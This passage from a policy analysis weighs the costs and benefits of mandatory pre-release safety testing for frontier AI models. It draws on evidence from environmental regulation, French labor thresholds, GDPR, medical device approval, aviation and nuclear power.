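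Compliance costs appear small for the largest developers, so the main cost of testing is probably delay. Officials know less about how much business a developer gains by launching while its rivals are still testing. In the two-firm example, that gain determines whether companies need a law. The delays of June 2026 offer little evidence of how large it is, because they partly offset each other.

Developers could supply some of these numbers. They know how sales changed during each delay, how many customers returned, and how much buyers paid for safer versions. They have little reason to publish this information, but a law that required testing could also require developers to report the figures confidentially to the regulator.

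## What regulation did to innovation in other fields

Nobody has good data yet on how testing affects frontier AI developers, but other industries have had safety, privacy and labor rules for decades. Economists have measured what happened to patents, new products and profits when those rules changed. Their results may not carry over to frontier AI, where a few developers release new models every few months and keep changing them after release, and where a failure can hurt people who never used the product.

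### The Porter hypothesis

Until the early 1990s, virtually all economists thought that environmental rules reduced profits. They reasoned that a rule against pollution takes away some of a factory's options, and that if the factory had a profitable way to pollute less, it would presumably be using it already. The Harvard economist Michael Porter disagreed, declaring that well-designed regulation could make firms more competitive (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, 2011). Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in a 1995 paper, cited by Abiri, that regulation can prompt "innovation offsets", improvements that repay some of the cost of compliance, or even more than all of it.

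Economists distinguish a weak form of this hypothesis from a strong one. Suppose a rule costs a factory $10 million a year, and its engineers respond with a new process that saves $4 million. The weak form is true here, because the rule led to innovation, but the strong form is false, because the factory is still $6 million worse off. If the new process saved $12 million, both would be true. Under a third, narrow form, only certain kinds of rules prompt innovation.

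The evidence is much better for the weak form of the Porter hypothesis. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) describes a 2008 study by Lanoie and colleagues that tested both forms. Regulation led firms to spend more on research and development, but its net effect on their business performance was negative. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, also cited by Abiri, concluded that regulation can prompt innovation in cleaner technologies and generally has small effects on competitiveness. The published version of *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* calls the evidence conflicting.

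Researchers have also tested the weak form more often, according to *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025), which examined 84 of the most cited papers on the subject from 2016 to 2022. Someone who counts favorable papers without checking which form they tested could easily overestimate how much regulation helps profits.

The weak form is also a modest claim. A law against AI misuse would almost certainly lead developers to invent better misuse filters, but the engineers who built them might otherwise have improved the model in some other way. In that case, the law would have redirected innovation without increasing it. Supporters of regulation need the strong form to show that regulation helps developers commercially. Neither form covers how many firms can compete.

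The old objection, that firms would already have taken any profitable opportunity, is less convincing when firms compete to launch first. In the two-firm example, each firm would earn more if both tested, but would earn less if it tested alone. A rule requiring both to test can therefore raise profits even if neither firm has overlooked an opportunity. This is a reason to think the strong form could hold for AI, but the pollution studies don't show that it does.

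### French firms that stayed small

Some of the best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from France, where a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many new duties, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to study how regulation affects patents. Its data cover more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to the technology think tank ITIF (2021).

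They first compared firms of different sizes. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, as if firms there were avoiding growth. But those firms might differ from larger ones in other ways, so the researchers also looked at what happened when demand grew in a firm's export markets. Most firms responded by innovating more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less.

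This is fairly strong causal evidence, because foreign demand doesn't depend on a French firm's plans and the effect appears where one would expect it under the law. The estimate for the whole economy is less certain because it depends on an economic model. Aghion and colleagues calculate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. After 20 years, the economy would be about 2% smaller than without the rules.

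The loss was confined to incremental patents. A firm that has to pay a large fixed cost for growing won't pursue an invention that takes it from 49 employees to 52, but it may still pursue one that takes it to 500. Frontier developers are mostly pursuing the second kind. The result is more relevant to a company whose revenue is approaching $500 million, the threshold for heavier duties in New York and Illinois. Even for such a company, the effect should be small if the estimates of compliance costs are roughly right. Lawmakers could reduce it further by phasing in the duties.

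The French rules also concern employee protection, not product safety, so a study of them can measure the cost of a threshold but not whether testing improves a product.

### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison because it applies to software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove about a third of available apps off the store and that the number of new apps each quarter then fell by almost half.

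Most apps that left had few users, so their loss mattered little. The missing new apps could matter much more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, so the law seems to have prevented hits as well as failures. Developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a more expensive launch can deter both. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would lose about 32% of the benefit they get from apps, not counting the value of better privacy.

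A response from the University of Oxford (2022) offers another explanation for the apps that disappeared, which is that Google removed outdated ones. Google announced the removals in December 2017, and they were the first large purge in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number on its store fell by only about a tenth over the following quarters, in line with an earlier decline. If the GDPR had driven out a third of all apps, Apple's store should have lost many more.

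The response is convincing about the apps that left but less so about the apps that were never released. Janßen and colleagues show that new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which a purge by Google can't explain. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers are direct evidence of some effect, but one much too small to account for the loss of a third of the store's apps. The law covers any app that processes Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based, so the researchers had no good group of unaffected apps for comparison. The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but nobody can estimate the size of the reduction with much confidence.

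A compliance cost that would make a hobbyist abandon an app won't stop a frontier developer, but the companies that build products on frontier models are much more like app developers. There are thousands of them and nobody knows which will succeed, so a fixed cost for each new product could prevent some very useful ones. This is a good reason not to apply duties meant for frontier models to the products built on them.

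### What doctors learned from longer trials

Neither of those laws requires anyone to test a product before selling it. Medical devices are better evidence about testing, especially coronary stents, the small tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open. Until the EU changed its rules in 2017, a manufacturer could sell a stent there after showing only that it was safe. In the United States, the manufacturer also had to show that the stent worked, which often required a large clinical trial. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the two markets from 2004 to 2013.

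The stricter rule left American doctors with fewer stents to choose from, an average of 11 compared with 39 for European doctors. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months later. But Americans knew much more about the stents they were getting. Manufacturers had published a trial for 85% of the stents approved in the United States, with 1,313 patients on average. Only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published trial, with 280 patients on average.

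Grennan and Town tested whether doctors valued this information by looking at how European hospitals used stents that were still in American trials. Use of these stents rose over time and became steadier, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. Use of stents that were not in American trials showed neither pattern. Manufacturers chose their better stents for American trials, but uncertainty about quality was similar for both groups of stents at the start, so this choice doesn't explain why use became steadier for only one group.

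Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that the best policy would have required trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe's, about what the United States required. This is some of the best evidence that mandatory testing before sale can be worth a long delay. It doesn't show what would happen without any safety testing, because both markets required it.

A delay of 16 months would make no sense for most frontier models, because a newer model would replace them before the test ended. Suppose a product would sell for *L* months without a test, and a test delays it by *D* months but makes it more valuable by a share *g* for the rest of that time. The test is worthwhile for users if (1 + *g*)(*L* − *D*) is greater than *L*, so *g* must be greater than *D*/(*L* − *D*):

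| Product | Months on sale without a test | Delay | Gain in value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 60 | 16 months | 36% |
| AI model | 6 | 1 month | 20% |
| AI model | 6 | 2 weeks | 9% |

The calculation overstates what users lose by waiting, because they can keep using an older product. It also leaves out harm to other people, which matters much more for a frontier model than for a stent.

Europe benefited from American trials without paying for them. Grennan and Town estimate that the benefit Europeans got from stents would have fallen by 6.4% if the United States had tested as little as Europe did. A country without frontier developers could similarly gain from American or British tests of AI models, but only if the testers publish enough for others to use. CAISI's confidential reports would help such a country much less.

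Grennan and Town also found almost no sign that European doctors learned about stents from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and how the patient fared. They estimate that the total benefit from stents would have risen by 15 to 18% if such records had been free and as informative as trials. AI developers can track use more easily, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can record every request, but such records help more with common errors than with rare catastrophes.

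### Lighter rules for familiar devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices usually need clinical evidence and full approval, which costs a firm about $75 million on average. Class II devices go through a lighter review that costs about $24 million and takes ten months, and makers of Class I devices generally only register their factories. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares what happened to these devices with what happened to similar ones that stayed in their class.

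| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Large increase | Modest increase |
| Firms entering the market for the first time | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Serious injuries and other adverse events | No clear change | Fewer |

The first change also led existing manufacturers to enter markets they had avoided. The price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32% after the second change. Smaller firms with little experience of regulation increased their innovation most, which fits the argument that approval costs protect established companies.

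The percentages look large partly because they start from small numbers. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler reports that a device type moved from Class III to Class II gained about 2.3 new products a year, from a base of 0.5. Fiedler also doubts that the result would apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose unusual ones to move.

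The finding that safety improved is the most surprising and the least secure. Fiedler points out that the FDA's database of adverse events began including reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, and that many devices moved to Class I around the same time. A comparison group corrects for the new reports only if they affected both groups equally. An earlier version of the study had more worrying results for devices moved from Class III to Class II. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reports that hospitalizations linked to these devices increased after the move, though deaths and life-threatening events did not.

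One of Rogers's two explanations for the improvement in safety is that engineers already knew how these devices could fail. Rogers warns that if the FDA relaxes its rules while engineers are still learning this, it can encourage innovation but also raise the risk. Frontier models are at that early stage, as the hacking incidents of 2026 showed, so the study gives little support for relaxing tests of the most capable models. It gives more support for exempting older models that millions of people have used for a year.

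The other explanation is that manufacturers lost some protection from lawsuits. A firm could defend itself in court by showing that it had met the Class II requirements, but it had no such defense for a Class I device. Injuries fell mainly among larger firms, which can't escape a judgment through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can. If Rogers is right, this is evidence against the safe harbor that Dean Ball suggested for certified AI developers. But lawsuits can't replace testing for the worst dangers, because a disaster could cost more than even the largest developer owns, and bankruptcy would then limit what the developer paid, as it does for small firms.

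### The first product through a new process

A company that invents a new kind of medical device may have to wait while the regulator works out how to assess it. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first high-risk device of its kind took 34% longer, or about 7.2 months more, to get approved than the devices that followed. Stern estimates that a delay this long adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

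OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, attributes the longer delays for new technology mainly to an unfamiliar procedure rather than to the difficulty of understanding the technology. Neither the applicant nor the FDA knew what the application should contain or how the FDA would judge it. If so, a regulator could shorten the delay without lowering its standards by publishing clear instructions earlier.

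Smaller companies may suffer more from such a delay. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that private companies with revenue under $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the truly new ones. The delay could explain this, but so could the higher cost of inventing something new.

The GPT-5.6 review in June 2026 fits Stern's account, since officials were still designing the process. But any gain from that experience may not last, because AI testers may have to invent new procedures whenever models gain a dangerous new ability, whereas the FDA can apply what it learned from the first stent to later ones.

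Studies of food and farming suggest that companies can tolerate a fairly long wait for approval if they can predict it. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research on genetically modified crops, which found that companies suspended further investment when approvals took more than six years, but that consistent and timely regulators didn't unduly deter them. It also cites an estimate that an approval process of 12 to 18 months for new food ingredients left companies with an annual return of about 16 to 26%, within or slightly above their usual target of 15 to 25%.

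These companies can tolerate a wait because their products sell for many years. Delay hurts device makers in Europe more. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* explains that a patent's term starts when the company files for it, so each month of assessment after filing leaves one month less of protection. A predictable 12-month wait that a food company could tolerate might use up a frontier model's entire lead over its rivals.

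### When a failure hurts the whole industry

All these studies measure what regulation costs or prevents in normal times. A company can also lose a great deal when oversight fails, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. American airlines couldn't fly the MAX for 20 months, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion.

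One case can't establish that stricter oversight would have saved Boeing money overall. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the software, so a larger government team might have been deceived too. A deeper review would also have to cover aircraft without a serious flaw. If one new design in 20 had a flaw that would cost $18 billion, and the review would catch half of these flaws, it would save a manufacturer $450 million per design on average. The manufacturer would come out ahead if the review cost less than that, including the cost of delay.

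The case is still a useful warning for AI. Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and the people checking its work depended on the company for both their jobs and their information. AI auditors could end up in the same position. Boeing bore much of the cost because everybody could see which aircraft had crashed. If a criminal used an open-weight model to attack a hospital, investigators might never identify the model, in which case the developer would lose nothing.

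Nuclear power shows how one company's accident can hurt the rest of the industry. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut down eight of its reactors. In the United States, regulators tightened their rules after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and utilities had to redesign half-built plants. Utilities had already been canceling orders since the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed, and high interest rates made long projects more expensive. The tighter rules probably raised costs too, and opponents of regulation often blame them for the industry's decline, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of the decline the rules caused.

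Late rule changes should cost AI developers less than they cost reactor builders, because a developer can replace a filter without tearing out concrete, though retraining a model costs much more. Careful developers also have a selfish reason to want rules for careless ones, because if one company's model caused a disaster, the public might turn against all of them.

Nuclear regulators have also had to work out how to test software. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a method that helps operators prove that a plant's control software is reliable enough for a license. Such methods run the software in many randomly chosen but realistic situations. If it passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than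 once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

An AI developer could easily run 30,000 tests, but the result would apply only to the version it tested. A reactor's control software may stay the same for years, while a developer might change its model or filters every week and would have to restart the count each time. The method also assumes that the tests resemble real use. An attacker looks for an unusual request that works, so a model could pass all 30,000 tests and still fail against the first serious attack.

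### Microsoft's eight case studies

In December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gathered outside experts on eight fields, including aviation, nuclear energy, medicines and cybersecurity, who wrote case studies on how each field tests for risk. The company drew on these for its white paper *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025). Microsoft describes the experts as independent, but it chose them and decided which lessons to draw. The case studies mainly explain how testing developed and works, so they are better evidence about how to design tests than about whether testing increases innovation.

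Alp's aviation case study describes testing as part of engineering as well as a legal hurdle. Manufacturers test first to develop a design and check that it works, then to show the regulator that it complies, and finally to confirm that each finished aircraft matches the design. They would do much of this without a law, so regulation is not responsible for all of the cost of testing or all of the safety that results.

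Benamouzig and Carpenter's study of medicines is closer to the Porter hypothesis, arguing that modern drugs and systematic testing developed together. Supporters of strict approval argue that it made people willing to buy new drugs and so encouraged companies to develop them. That is plausible, but the history doesn't rule out that the industry succeeded because of scientific advances and would have grown faster with lighter rules.

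Cantero and colleagues, writing on nuclear energy, distinguish rules that tell a company how to do something from rules that set a limit on risk and let the company decide how to meet it. Risk limits leave more room for new ideas, so they seem better suited to AI models that change every few months. But a regulator can enforce a limit only if it can measure the risk, as it can measure pollution at a factory's chimney. Until it can measure AI risks, it may have to require particular precautions, such as isolating test computers from the internet, even if some soon become outdated.

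Microsoft reports in its summary of the eight fields that strict testing before release, as in aviation and medicine, offers strong assurance of safety but can be expensive and slow to adapt. Cybersecurity testing and bank stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a crisis, are more flexible, and the testers often look for weaknesses to fix rather than reasons to punish the company. The voluntary work of CAISI and AISI is closer to this second approach. Smith's December 2026 proposal is closer to the first, and a year earlier his company had described the kind of systems he cited in its support as slow to adapt.

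The experts on genome editing and nanotechnology said that risks in their fields are hard to judge until somebody applies the technology to a particular use. This is a reason to be cautious about testing an AI model in isolation, since the same model might draft letters or run a factory. The problem is smaller for the ability to break into computer networks, which testers can measure before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

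Experts in all eight fields also agreed that early choices about testing are hard to scale down or undo. Strict systems often began after a well-documented disaster and then took decades to build. Congress may not have decades, but it could make early choices somewhat easier to change by giving an AI testing law an expiry date, so that lawmakers would have to look at the results before renewing it.
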